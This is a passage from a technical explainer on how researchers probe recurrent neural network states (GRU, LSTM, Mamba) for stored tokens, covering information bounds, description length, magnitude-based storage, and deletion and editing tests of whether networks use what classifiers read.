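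where H(x) is the uncertainty about the token beforehand and H(x | h) is what remains once the state is known. The second term is unknown, but a classifier puts a limit on it. If q(x | h) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct token, its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(x | h), and

cross-entropy = H(x | h) + average divergence of q from the true probabilities

The divergence can't be negative, so

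I(x; h) ≥ H(x) − cross-entropy

A profession drawn from 20 equally likely ones has an entropy H(x) of 4.32 bits. If a classifier's cross-entropy is 1.5 bits on held-out states, the states contain at least 2.8 bits of information about the profession.

The bound is more informative than accuracy when a token is rare. If a token occurs in 5% of sequences, H(x) is 0.286 bits. A classifier that always gives the token a probability of 5% has a cross-entropy of 0.286 bits, so its bound is zero even though its accuracy is 95%. The classifier in the earlier example, which labels 80% of each class correctly, gives a bound of 0.056 bits if it reports the right probability for each of its two answers, which shows that the state contains a little information about the token.

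Unlike accuracies, bounds in bits can also be meaningfully added across distances if the tokens are independent, because the state's information about all the tokens together is then at least the sum of its information about each. Adding the bounds for distances 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a lower limit on the state's total memory for recent tokens, much as memory capacity adds up squared correlations.

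Like accuracy, the bound should be estimated on held-out data, using probabilities that the researcher hasn't distorted with class weights. Confident errors raise the cross-entropy sharply, because giving the correct token a probability of 0.001 produces a loss of about ten bits. If the cross-entropy exceeds H(x), the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, but adjusting the classifier's confidence on a separate validation set can often improve it. An estimate from a small test set can still exceed the true bound because of sampling error.

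### The case for the strongest classifier, and the case for a simple one

Every classifier gives a lower bound on the information the state holds about the property, and the one with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the best-performing classifier they can find, however complex. They called Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a state that encodes the property and a classifier that learns the task "a false dichotomy". They also argued that choosing classifiers by selectivity favours those that memorise badly, because a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, and that memorisation is a legitimate part of knowing a language.

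Their alternative to the control task is a control function, which strips information from the representation. The current-token baseline described earlier is one example. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) used information theory to defend the distinction between what the representation holds and what the classifier learns. They also showed that control tasks and control functions have the same errors, apart from irrelevant terms. In their experiments, the two methods largely agreed on which classifiers to choose.

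The argument for strong classifiers is sound if the question is how much information the state contains, but for short inputs that question often has a trivial answer. Pimentel and colleagues proved that if BERT, a Transformer language model, represents every sentence differently, its representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. The proof ignores limits on numerical precision, which mean that a recurrent network with a state of fixed size must eventually give different sequences the same state. But SCAN has only 20,910 commands, and nearly any network with 128 units will give each of them a different final state, even with random weights. An ideal classifier could then recover every word from that state, so its retention curve would be flat at 100% and couldn't be used to compare networks.

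Real classifiers are far from ideal, so measured differences partly reflect how hard the information is to extract. In theory, BERT's representations can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than a fixed embedding of the word. Yet Pimentel and colleagues' own estimates for Turkish were 0.13 bits lower for BERT than for fastText embeddings, although they had trained 50 classifiers for each estimate and kept the best. They acknowledged that the field needed a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract.

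The main reason to prefer simple classifiers is that they test whether information is easy to extract. A recurrent network's output layer usually computes weighted sums of the state, so a linear classifier tests for information that this layer could use immediately. However, the network's own updates are non-linear, so over several steps it may extract information that no linear classifier can read from the current state. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using the least expressive classifier unless there is a reason to use a more complex one, and comparing its results with those from random representations and control tasks. When the target is a token's identity, the control task needs the mismatched pairs described above.

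When researchers train both a linear and a non-linear classifier, the non-linear one should be as powerful as the data can support, and each needs a baseline from the same kind of classifier trained on an untrained network's states. If the trained network gives higher accuracy than the untrained one only with the linear classifier, training has probably reorganised the information more than it has increased it.

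### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a classifier's accuracy and the effort of training it in one measure, called description length. This is the total number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels as compactly as possible, when both have the states but only Alice has the labels. If the states have a clear relationship to the labels, a classifier soon learns to predict most of the labels, and Alice needs to send little more.

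Their online code needs only an ordinary classifier. Alice sends the first t₁ of n labels without any predictions, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same classifier on those examples, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until they reach the end. With S blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the length is

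L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ q_i(x_j | h_j)

where q_i is the classifier trained on the first t_i examples. A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the classifier's weights directly. The two gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments, and the online code is easier to implement.

Suppose two networks each provide 10,000 states, and each state is labeled with one of 20 equally likely earlier tokens. The first 1,000 labels take 4,322 bits to encode for either network. For network A, a classifier trained on those labels encodes the next 4,000 at 0.5 bits each, and after retraining on all 5,000 it encodes the rest at the same rate, for a total of 8,822 bits. For network B, the classifier uses 3 bits per label for the next 4,000 and 0.5 for the rest, for a total of 18,822 bits. Both classifiers end with the same cross-entropy,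 but the one for network B needs many more examples to reach it.

Voita and Titov found large differences in description length where accuracy differed little. On ELMo's embedding layer, a classifier with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity was negative. The online description length was 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten settings of classifier size and depth on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was always shorter for the real ones. On a larger dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained first LSTM layer and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the description lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

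These results concern grammar. For earlier tokens, untrained states might instead give shorter descriptions than trained ones, in line with Zhang and Bowman's findings. Renaming the tokens only relabels the classifier's outputs, so it leaves the description length unchanged too, and the useful comparison is again with an untrained network. Both networks need the same number of examples in the same order. Each sequence should also stay within a single block, just as it should stay on one side of the split between training and test data.

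## Low accuracy when the token is stored

A recurrent network can repeat a whole input sequence even when a classifier trained on its state recovers almost none of it. In the clearest case, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU with 64 units repeated 97% of sequences exactly. It could not look back at the input while repeating it, so for nearly every sequence, its state at the end of the input must have contained the whole sequence. Yet a linear classifier trained on that state recovered only 1% of the sequences, and a multi-layer classifier recovered 4%.

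These scores must refer to whole sequences, because guessing would get a single symbol right 3.3% of the time. Scoring whole sequences may overstate the failure. Nearly all the test sequences had at least four symbols, and a classifier that got each symbol right 43% of the time, independently of the others, would recover only about 1% of such sequences. The linear classifier may therefore have recovered some positions quite well, but the paper doesn't give accuracy by position. Even so, 43% is a poor score for symbols that the network almost never gets wrong.

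### Storage by magnitude

The small GRUs appear to record a symbol's position by how strongly they write the symbol into the state. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model to show how this works. The model adds each symbol's vector to the state, multiplied by a scale that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.4 at every step. After three symbols the state is

h = x_1 + 0.4 x_2 + 0.16 x_3

Suppose there are only three symbols, A, B and C, and each has its own entry in the state. The model reads B, C, B and then repeats the sequence:

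| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Read C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Read B | 0 | 1.16 | 0.4 |
| Output B, subtract 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Output C, subtract 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Output B, subtract 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model outputs the symbol with the largest entry. It then receives that symbol as its next input and subtracts it at the matching scale, which exposes the next one. This works because the later symbols together can never outweigh an earlier one. If the earlier symbol has weight 1, the later weights 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … add up to about 0.67. The same holds for any factor below 0.5. This is called an "onion representation" because each layer has to be removed before the next can be read.

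A linear classifier can identify the first symbol of this state perfectly by choosing the largest entry, but it cannot reliably identify the second. If A's entry is 0.4, A came second. If the entry is 1, A came first and not second, and if it is 1.4, A came both first and second. The correct answer to "was A second?" therefore goes from yes to no and back to yes as the entry rises, whereas a linear classifier can change its answer only once. The entries for B and C don't help, since B and C are interchangeable and the three entries always add up to 1.56. A retention curve for this model would show perfect accuracy for the oldest symbol and lower accuracy for the newer ones, although the state contains all of them exactly.

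To read the GRUs, Csordás and colleagues trained a classifier that follows the same procedure. It identifies the strongest symbol, subtracts a learned vector for that symbol at a learned scale, and repeats. It recovered 97% of the sequences from the 64-unit GRU. A newly trained GRU decoder recovered 98% when it received its own previous output at each step, but only 25% when it did not. The network's output depends only on the state, so a large enough multi-layer classifier could in principle learn the whole procedure without this feedback. Csordás and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a decoder without feedback can't read such a state at all. But the comparison does show that removing symbols one at a time helped far more than a flexible classifier did.

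Conditional probing, described earlier, is a simpler way to do the same thing. In the toy model, a linear classifier that receives the first symbol along with the state can subtract that symbol and read the second without error. Since the symbols are random, knowing the first doesn't help guess the second, so any improvement must come from the state. No one seems to have tried this on the GRUs.

### Why larger networks are easier to read

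The gap between the classifiers closes as the GRUs grow. The table shows the percentage of whole sequences recovered:

| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Multi-layer | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Removing symbols one at a time | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear, GRU trained without feedback | 31 | 89 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

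The way the gates close may explain this result. In the GRU with 1,024 units, different units abruptly stop admitting new input at different positions. Each position therefore has its own units, which a linear classifier can read separately. In the 64-unit GRU, all the gates close gradually and together, so each symbol enters the same units at a smaller scale than the one before it.

Lack of space, which Csordás and colleagues give as the reason for the difference, is only part of the explanation. Giving each symbol at each position its own direction takes 30 × 9 = 270 directions (they write 300), far more than 64 units can keep fully separate, while storage by magnitude needs only 30. But the GRUs in the last row of the table received a blank token at each output step instead of their own previous output, so they couldn't remove symbols in the same way. With 64 units they still repeated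 practically every sequence, and a linear classifier recovered 89% of the sequences from their states. A linearly readable encoding therefore fits into 64 units, and the GRU with feedback learned a different one because its way of producing output made that possible.

### Interventions on the GRUs

A classifier's success doesn't show that the network uses magnitudes. The classifier that removes symbols one at a time also recovered 96% of sequences from the 64-unit GRU trained without feedback, even though that network stores them differently. Csordás and colleagues therefore edited the states and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

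Their first edit assumed that each position occupies its own part of the state. They learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, and copied the dimensions for chosen positions from the state of another sequence. If the assumption is right, the GRU should output the original sequence with the other sequence's symbols at those positions. This worked 100% of the time with 1,024 units and 91% with 512, but 18% with 256 and at most 1% in smaller networks. A version that assumed the state stores pairs of neighbouring symbols worked 97% of the time with 256 units and 54% with 128, but only 1% with 64 or 48. A linear classifier recovered 89% of the 256-unit GRU's sequences, even though that GRU does not store positions in separate parts of its state.

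The second edit tested storage by magnitude. To replace the symbol at position j, it adds the difference between the vectors of the new and old symbols, multiplied by a scale that depends on j:

h' = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

Here e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two symbols, and g, γ, β and b are learned values for each unit. The edit produced the right sequence 87% of the time with 64 units and 83% with 48. Fixing γ and β at 1 reduced accuracy with 64 units to 21%, so the learned scaling by position accounts for most of the success.

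Small size alone does not prevent the first kind of edit from working, since replacing pairs succeeded 95% of the time on the 64-unit GRU trained without feedback. The second edit's success is ambiguous on its own, because it also succeeded 94% of the time with 1,024 units. The paper suggests that this edit can imitate abrupt gates by combining different rates of decay across units. The evidence for storage by magnitude in the small GRUs is therefore the combined result that editing by scale works there and editing separate parts of the state does not.

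*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists this result among the counterexamples to the view that networks represent every feature as a direction. It also notes that finding a linear encoding for one feature doesn't justify assuming one for another. For instance, a researcher who can read grammatical number linearly from an LSTM can't assume that word identity can be read the same way.

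Numerical precision also matters when a network stores symbols by magnitude. At a factor of 0.4, the seventh symbol has a scale of 0.004 and the ninth 0.0007. The 16-bit format bf16, common in machine learning, rounds numbers just above 1 to steps of about 0.008. Saving states in bf16 to save disk space could therefore erase the symbols with the smallest scales. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs could learn such encodings even when they ran in bf16, perhaps because several units held copies of the same content. A researcher can avoid the risk by saving states at the precision the network uses.

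### Curves that look like forgetting

Linear classifiers can fail in larger networks too, and in a pattern that is easy to mistake for forgetting. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained networks with 256 units to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols from a set of 20. All of the networks did this without a single error on the test set. The authors then trained a linear classifier for each position on the encoder's final state, with these accuracies in per cent:

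| Position in the input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| GRU, reversing | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM, copying | 100 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| LSTM, reversing | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100 |

Position 1 is the furthest back, so the retention curves of the two reversing networks fall steeply with distance. Both networks still output the first symbol correctly every time, so the curves don't show that the networks lose old symbols, although most readers would take them that way. In the copying networks, the oldest symbol is the easiest to recover. In all four networks, accuracy is highest for the symbol that comes first in the output and generally falls for later ones, apart from a rise at the last position when copying. Storage by magnitude would produce this order,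 since the next symbol to output has to dominate the state, but Zhang and McCoy did not test that explanation. In simple recurrent networks without gates, the classifiers were at least 99.8% accurate at every position.

Some of the missing accuracy may come from undertrained classifiers, which made only five passes over 40,000 sequences. Zhang and McCoy also derived linear classifiers without training them on the labels directly. They fitted a model that builds the state as a sum of contributions, one for each symbol in its position, and then inverted it. For the first symbol in the reversing LSTM, the derived classifier scored 75.6%, ten points more than the trained one. The derived classifier used the memory cell as well as h_t, which may explain the difference if the trained classifier used only h_t. If the trained classifier also used the cell, it had not reached the best linear solution.

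How the target is defined can matter as much as the choice of classifier. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Transformer trained on Othello moves. Linear classifiers at first failed to recover the state of the board, while two-layer classifiers had error rates as low as 1.7%. Later researchers succeeded with linear classifiers by labelling each piece as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Similarly, the target in a memory test can be "the third symbol" or "the symbol three steps back". The toy model gives the third symbol a scale of 0.16 in every sequence, but the scale of the symbol three steps back depends on the sequence's length. The second target would therefore be much harder to recover with a single classifier for all lengths.

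Trying more flexible classifiers is a reasonable response to a low score, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that an unrestricted classifier can produce a positive result just because it is powerful. For random tokens, as explained earlier, the main danger is that a flexible classifier hides how hard the token is to extract. The classifier that removes symbols one at a time is a good compromise because it builds in a specific hypothesis about the encoding instead of adding general flexibility.

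### A Mamba state that seemed to contain nothing

A classifier may also fail because of what the researcher does to the state before training. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) tested whether the states of a frozen Mamba model with 130 million parameters could serve as summaries of sentences. One task used CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. A classifier trained on the final recurrent state labelled all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable. Because 721 of them are acceptable, its accuracy was 69%, but its Matthews correlation was 0. All three training runs gave the same result. Classifiers trained on the model's outputs did better, with a correlation of 0.25 both for outputs taken at the end of each 32-token block and for the average output over all tokens.

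Wagh and Singh argue that the classifier failed because its input was practically constant, so it could do no better than pick the more common label. The states for pairs of unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

High cosine similarity doesn't mean that information is missing, however. Suppose every state is the sum of a shared vector and a part specific to the sentence, and that the specific part is r times as long as the shared one. If the specific parts of different sentences are unrelated, the expected similarity is about

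1 / (1 + r²)

A similarity of 0.9999 corresponds to r = 0.01, so the part that distinguishes sentences is 1% as long as the part they share. That is still far larger than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers. Subtracting the average state and rescaling each number across the training sentences would remove the shared part and enlarge the rest. Yarden and colleagues standardised their states this way before they recovered professions from Mamba-2. The classifier in the CoLA experiment instead began with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each vector and so leaves the shared direction dominant.

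Two of Wagh and Singh's own results suggest that the classifier's input was not constant. A classifier trained on the same kind of final state correctly judged whether film reviews were positive or negative 79.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% and 84.4% for the two kinds of output. The labels in that task are roughly balanced, so a constant input would give about 50%. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the block outputs were even more alike (0.9999) than the final states (0.9992), yet a classifier trained on block outputs reached a correlation of 0.25 on CoLA.

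Averaging is another likely cause. Each layer's recurrent state in this model is a table of 1,536 by 16 numbers, and Wagh and Singh averaged over the 16, leaving 1,536 numbers. Mamba instead combines each set of 16 using weights that depend on the current token. If the states for two sentences differ by +1 in one of the 16 numbers and by −1 in another, their averages are identical, but Mamba's weighted combinations could still differ. Wagh and Singh infer from the better scores for outputs that the model's learned readout preserves information that isn't linearly accessible in the raw state. Comparing outputs with an averaged state can't establish that, because the averaging may have removed the information.

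The paper also doesn't specify which layer the final state comes from or how the experiment treated padding, the filler tokens that bring sentences to a common length. It describes the states as converging "after 128 tokens", the maximum length, but most CoLA sentences are much shorter. If the model read a hundred or more identical filler tokens after each sentence, that alone would have made the states more alike.

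Scaling, averaging and padding are therefore all plausible explanations, and the published results don't distinguish between them. A decisive test would standardise the full state and read it at the last real token. It would also need a strong penalty on large weights (regularisation), since each layer has 24,576 numbers and CoLA has only about 8,500 training sentences. Even if the classifier failed under these conditions, that would reveal little about memory, because a state can preserve every word of a sentence without making it easy to tell whether the sentence is grammatical.

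Tests of token memory can also miss stored information when the classifier reads too small a part of the state. Airlangga and colleagues found that a small subset of Mamba's channels retains early tokens, and that disrupting those channels impaired recall of early items but not of recent ones. A classifier that receives only an average over channels, or only one layer, may miss these tokens. Wang and Reid obtained larger word counts from more layers, which is consistent with this.

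### Decoders that reconstruct the whole input

Reconstructing the entire text avoids choosing a target, but it makes low scores harder to interpret. In the Mamba study by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, the overlap between original and reconstruction fell steeply as passages grew from four tokens to 256. The size of the state can hardly explain the decline, because the recurrent state of the 130-million-parameter model contains 589,824 numbers across its 24 layers, or about 2,300 for each of 256 tokens. Either the model doesn't store enough of the text in the state, or the decoder can't recover it.

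The paper acknowledges that decoder errors and lost information are hard to separate, but argues that its method reproduces earlier findings on the effects of length, model size and position. This is weak evidence that the method measures lost information, because decoders also make more mistakes on longer texts, and the larger models in the study had larger decoders. The effects of length and model size would therefore appear even if every state kept all the information.

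An experiment with repeated tokens provides direct evidence of decoder error. Hossain and colleagues encoded a single token repeated between 4 and 256 times. The decoders produced the right token in over 90% of cases at every length, but from eight repetitions upwards they usually went on repeating it until they reached the limit of 300 tokens. Each decoder had trained on passages of one fixed length, so it could have learned when to stop without any information from the state. Its failure to stop therefore doesn't show that Mamba had forgotten the number of repetitions.

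*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) indicates roughly how much a decoder can gain by filling gaps with likely words. In one test, a model had to copy a passage while receiving the correct preceding tokens at each step. A model with no memory of the passage would still get about 42% of the tokens right by predicting each one from those before it.

Gap-filling complicates comparisons between types of text. For the 130-million-parameter model and 256 tokens, the overlap was 66.5 out of 100 for ordinary text and 0.5 for random numbers. The state may retain numbers poorly, but the decoder also can't guess random numbers as it can guess words, and it had little training on such sequences. Hossain and colleagues also reported scores of 65.3 for tweets in Standard American English and 59.7 for their counterparts in African American Vernacular English. A decoder with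 more training on the standard variety would score higher on it even if Mamba stored both equally well.

Errors accumulate because the decoder uses its own earlier output to predict each token. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right when all earlier tokens are correct, it completes a 256-token passage without error only 8% of the time and produces 91 correct tokens on average before its first mistake. Later tokens may then be wrong even if the state contains them. Supplying the correct preceding tokens prevents this but makes guessing easier. A good control is a second decoder that receives the same preceding tokens but no state. The difference between the two decoders' scores, preferably measured in bits as in the information bound described earlier, estimates what the state contributes.

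Accumulated errors may also explain the contradiction noted earlier. Hossain and colleagues write that early tokens were omitted most often, but the caption of the plot they cite lists more errors at later positions. The two statements could be based on different measurements. A token counts as omitted only if it appears nowhere in the reconstruction, whereas it counts as a position error if it isn't in the right place. If a decoder turns "A B C D E F" into "B C D E F", only the first token is missing, but every position is wrong. Both statements could therefore be true of the reconstructions, but they can't both describe the same plot, and the paper has no table of errors by position to settle which one does. Neither statement can be used as evidence about distance until someone recomputes the figures from the authors' code.

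Badger shows how to measure what a decoder misses by testing it on vectors known to contain the tokens. He trained an encoder and decoder together to reproduce 512-token passages from a single vector, and they got 92% of tokens right. He then froze the encoder and trained a new decoder on its vectors. The new decoder recovered 77%, so it missed at least 15% of the tokens even though the vectors contained them. Decoders recovered 5.5% from encoders trained to predict the next token and 4.7% from untrained ones. A 15-point shortfall can't alone explain accuracy that low, although vectors from a different kind of training may be harder to decode. The encoders were masked mixers, which combine positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention, so these figures don't apply to recurrent networks, but the same check can be used on them.

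### Checks before calling a token forgotten

The following order puts the cheap and most decisive checks first.

1. See whether the network can output the token. If a purely recurrent network reproduces a random token correctly, its state contains the token, whatever a classifier scores. In a model that also has attention, this check is uninformative.

2. Change only the token in question, run the network again and compare the two later states. If they differ by no more than rounding error over many sequences, the token is gone. A larger difference means that some trace remains, though other tokens may make it hard to identify.

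3. Train the same classifier to recover the current token, which almost any state contains. If it fails, the problem lies in the data, the scaling or the training.

4. Go back to what the classifier receives. It should get the state at the last real token, at full precision, without averaging, and with each number standardised on the training data. For an LSTM, test the memory cell too, and for a network with several layers, test all of them.

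5. Compare training and held-out accuracy for increasing amounts of data. If training accuracy is high and held-out accuracy is still rising, the classifier needs more examples. If both are low, it may be too simple or may not have trained for long enough.

6. Look at balanced accuracy and log loss. A classifier that always gives the commonest label may still assign higher probabilities to the right answers than to the wrong ones.

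7. Train separate classifiers for each position, then a non-linear one, and then one that also receives the tokens likely to dominate the state. If the last of these succeeds where the others fail, the network may be storing tokens by magnitude.

If the states in the second check differ and every classifier still fails, the results show only that these classifiers, with this much data, could not recover the token.

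## Checking whether the network uses what the classifier reads

A classifier can recover information from a network's state even when the network's output doesn't depend on that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately created such cases in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained bidirectional LSTMs to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision. A classifier still predicted the tense of new sentences from the final state with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. The sorting by tense was imperfect, so some sentences in other tenses probably remained, but tracking tense would still have helped the network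 little.

Much of this information came from the LSTMs' word embeddings, which were taken from another model. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full dataset with random initial embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from 74.6% to 63.0%. Part of what a classifier finds in a recurrent state may therefore come from the input vectors and have little to do with the network's task.

Their second experiment is closer to a memory test. The networks read two strings of the letters a and b and judged whether both began with the same letter. Half of the strings also had a c at a random later position, which was irrelevant to the task. A classifier could still tell from the final state whether a string contained a c, considerably more often than chance. With states of between 10 and 600 units, task accuracy hardly changed, but the classifier detected the c less well in smaller states.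 This fits the earlier suggestion that the SCAN encoders with attention kept words they didn't need because they had room for them. However, small states can also be harder to read even when they contain just as much information, as with the small GRUs in the previous section.

A network may also hold information that it is not using at the moment, either because it has already used it or because it will use it only if a particular question follows. Any test of use therefore has to specify which later output should depend on the token.

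The most convincing test is to change the content in the state and predict how the output will change. Deleting the content and checking whether performance drops gives weaker evidence, because a deletion can hurt performance for unrelated reasons. Measures of how much of the earlier input the state retains are even weaker evidence of use, since most of them don't concern any particular token.

### Correcting the state of an LSTM

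Giulianelli and colleagues used their classifiers for grammatical number to correct an LSTM language model. After the model had read the subject of a sentence, they paused it and applied classifiers to the hidden state and memory cell of both layers. They then moved each vector a small step in the direction that reduced the classifier's error E:

h' = h − 0.5 ∂E/∂h

For a logistic classifier with weights w, this adds 0.5(y − p)w to the state, where y is the correct label (0 or 1) and p is the probability the classifier gives to label 1. The edit is larger when p is further from y. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

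The network preferred the correct verb form in 85.4% of natural sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of meaningless but grammatical ones, up from 70.7%. There were only 41 natural sentences, so the first increase is three sentences. The second is 18 sentences out of 369, which is better evidence, although the meaningless sentences were all variants of the same 41.

In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited model gave "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75) as the next word. The edit lowered "suggest" to −6.44 and raised "suggests" to −5.69, while the scores of the words between "estimate" and the verb barely changed. The edit also made classifiers more accurate at later steps. Even classifiers trained on the gates improved, although Giulianelli and colleagues had not edited the gates directly, so the network had evidently carried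 the correction forward.

This is good evidence that the LSTM uses the direction the classifier found. Two controls that the study lacks would make it stronger: a random edit of the same size, which should have no consistent effect, and an edit towards the wrong number, which should cause errors. The gain in accuracy isn't a practical improvement to the model, because the researchers supplied the correct answer.

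The transfer tests described earlier suggest that the network changes how it encodes grammatical number after the subject. An edit can therefore fail when it uses a direction from a classifier trained at a different step, even if the network relies on the information. Before concluding that the network doesn't use the information, a researcher should train the classifier at the step to be edited, or at least check that it works there.

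Testing across steps also helped locate the errors. In sentences where the model chose the wrong verb form, classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. After a noun of the opposite number, accuracy fell below chance. The state probably contained that noun's number instead of the subject's, since a classifier can be reliably wrong only if the state contains information it can use. Giulianelli and colleagues instead interpreted the low accuracy as an absence of information.

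### Deleting what the classifier reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deletion. They trained a linear classifier for a property and removed from each vector the component that the classifier relied on. For a classifier with one weight vector w, the operation is

h' = h − w (w · h) / (w · w)

after which w · h' is zero, so the classifier can no longer distinguish the labels. A new classifier may still find the property in other directions, so they repeated the procedure until accuracy was within one percentage point of the base rate. Finally, they passed the cleaned vectors to the model's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

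Their model was BERT, a Transformer, but the method needs only a vector and an output that depends on it. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy without any deletion was about 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Classifier accuracy | Base rate | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Same number of random directions |
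|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column is essential because any large deletion does damage. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 leaves only 30, and deleting random directions did nearly as much harm as deleting those for grammatical relations. For parts of speech, the gap between the two columns is large, so the evidence that BERT uses the information is much stronger.

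Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a classifier can read but the network can do without. A classifier could identify them with 83 to 85% accuracy, but deleting this information did not make the network worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggested that earlier layers might already have used it, since their deletion affected only the final step from vector to word. When they hid the word to be predicted, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. Whether the network needs the information can therefore depend on the task.

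Across the six properties, classifier accuracy didn't correlate with importance, measured as the damage from deleting the property (rank correlation below 0.1 in magnitude, p = 0.871). But this result depends on using raw accuracy, which is highest for the type of name mostly because its base rate is 86.1%. If the properties are ranked by how far the classifier exceeds the base rate, the correlation with damage is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence that a classifier can read information the network doesn't use.

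A second control checks whether a deletion removed more than intended. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. For coarse parts of speech, word accuracy recovered to 97.3%, above its original level because of the extra training. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so deleting them must have removed other information too.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the main task more than the original method did, which by Elazar and colleagues' rule means there was no evidence that the network used the information. This didn't happen with two newer methods that delete less. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the average vectors of the different labels, and LEACE makes the smallest change that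 stops every linear classifier from recovering the label. The paper recommends starting with mean projection because it takes less computation.

To test memory, the researcher removes an earlier token's identity from h_t, lets the network continue, and checks an output that should depend on that token. In a recurrent network, however, the token's identity may survive elsewhere, such as in an LSTM's memory cell or another layer, and re-enter the edited state at the next step. Retraining the classifier on later states would reveal this. The deletion removes only what linear classifiers can read, so a network that stores tokens by magnitude, as the small GRUs did, could still use what remains.

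### Reading Mamba's states without labels

Wang and Reid studied both reading and use in Mamba models. Their readout is built from the model's own derivatives. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the recurrent state would affect the model's final-layer activations at the current token and all later ones. Averaging over positions in 1,000 Wikipedia passages gives a matrix

J = average of ∂(z_t + z_{t+1} + …)/∂h_t

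where z_u is the final-layer activation at token u. To read a state, they multiply it by J and pass the result through the model's output layer, which ranks every word in the vocabulary.

The main worry about flexible classifiers is that they can learn the task by themselves, but this readout can't because the procedure uses no labels. Scrambling the order of the numbers in the state confirmed that the readout depends on what the state contains. On two-step questions, scrambling cut Mamba-2's recovery score from 0.557 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1.

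The readout favours content that, on average, makes the model more likely to output a particular word, and it can miss content that affects the output only in response to a specific question. When Mamba-2 processed a prompt about the US state where the Space Needle is located, the state readout at one layer ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token, although the prompt never mentions the city. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" never entered the state readout's top 100, yet the model correctly answered 5. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

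The counts given earlier for lists of 80 words, 7.5 for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2, come from reading 63 layers. With only some of Mamba-1's layers, the count was 0.3. A word counts if it ranks in the top five at any one layer, so reading 63 layers allows 315 guesses at each point, and adding layers can raise the count but not lower it.

Some of those guesses could be right without memory of individual words. One of the lists contained 20 countries, then 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. If the state recorded only that the current items were cities, the model might still guess common city names, including some it had already read. Counting guesses of equally common cities that were not on the list would show how much this matters. The number of correct guesses also doesn't measure recall, because no question followed the lists.

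### Editing Mamba's states

Wang and Reid then used the readout's directions to replace one concept with another. If a and b are the directions for the old and new concepts, both of length 1, the edit is

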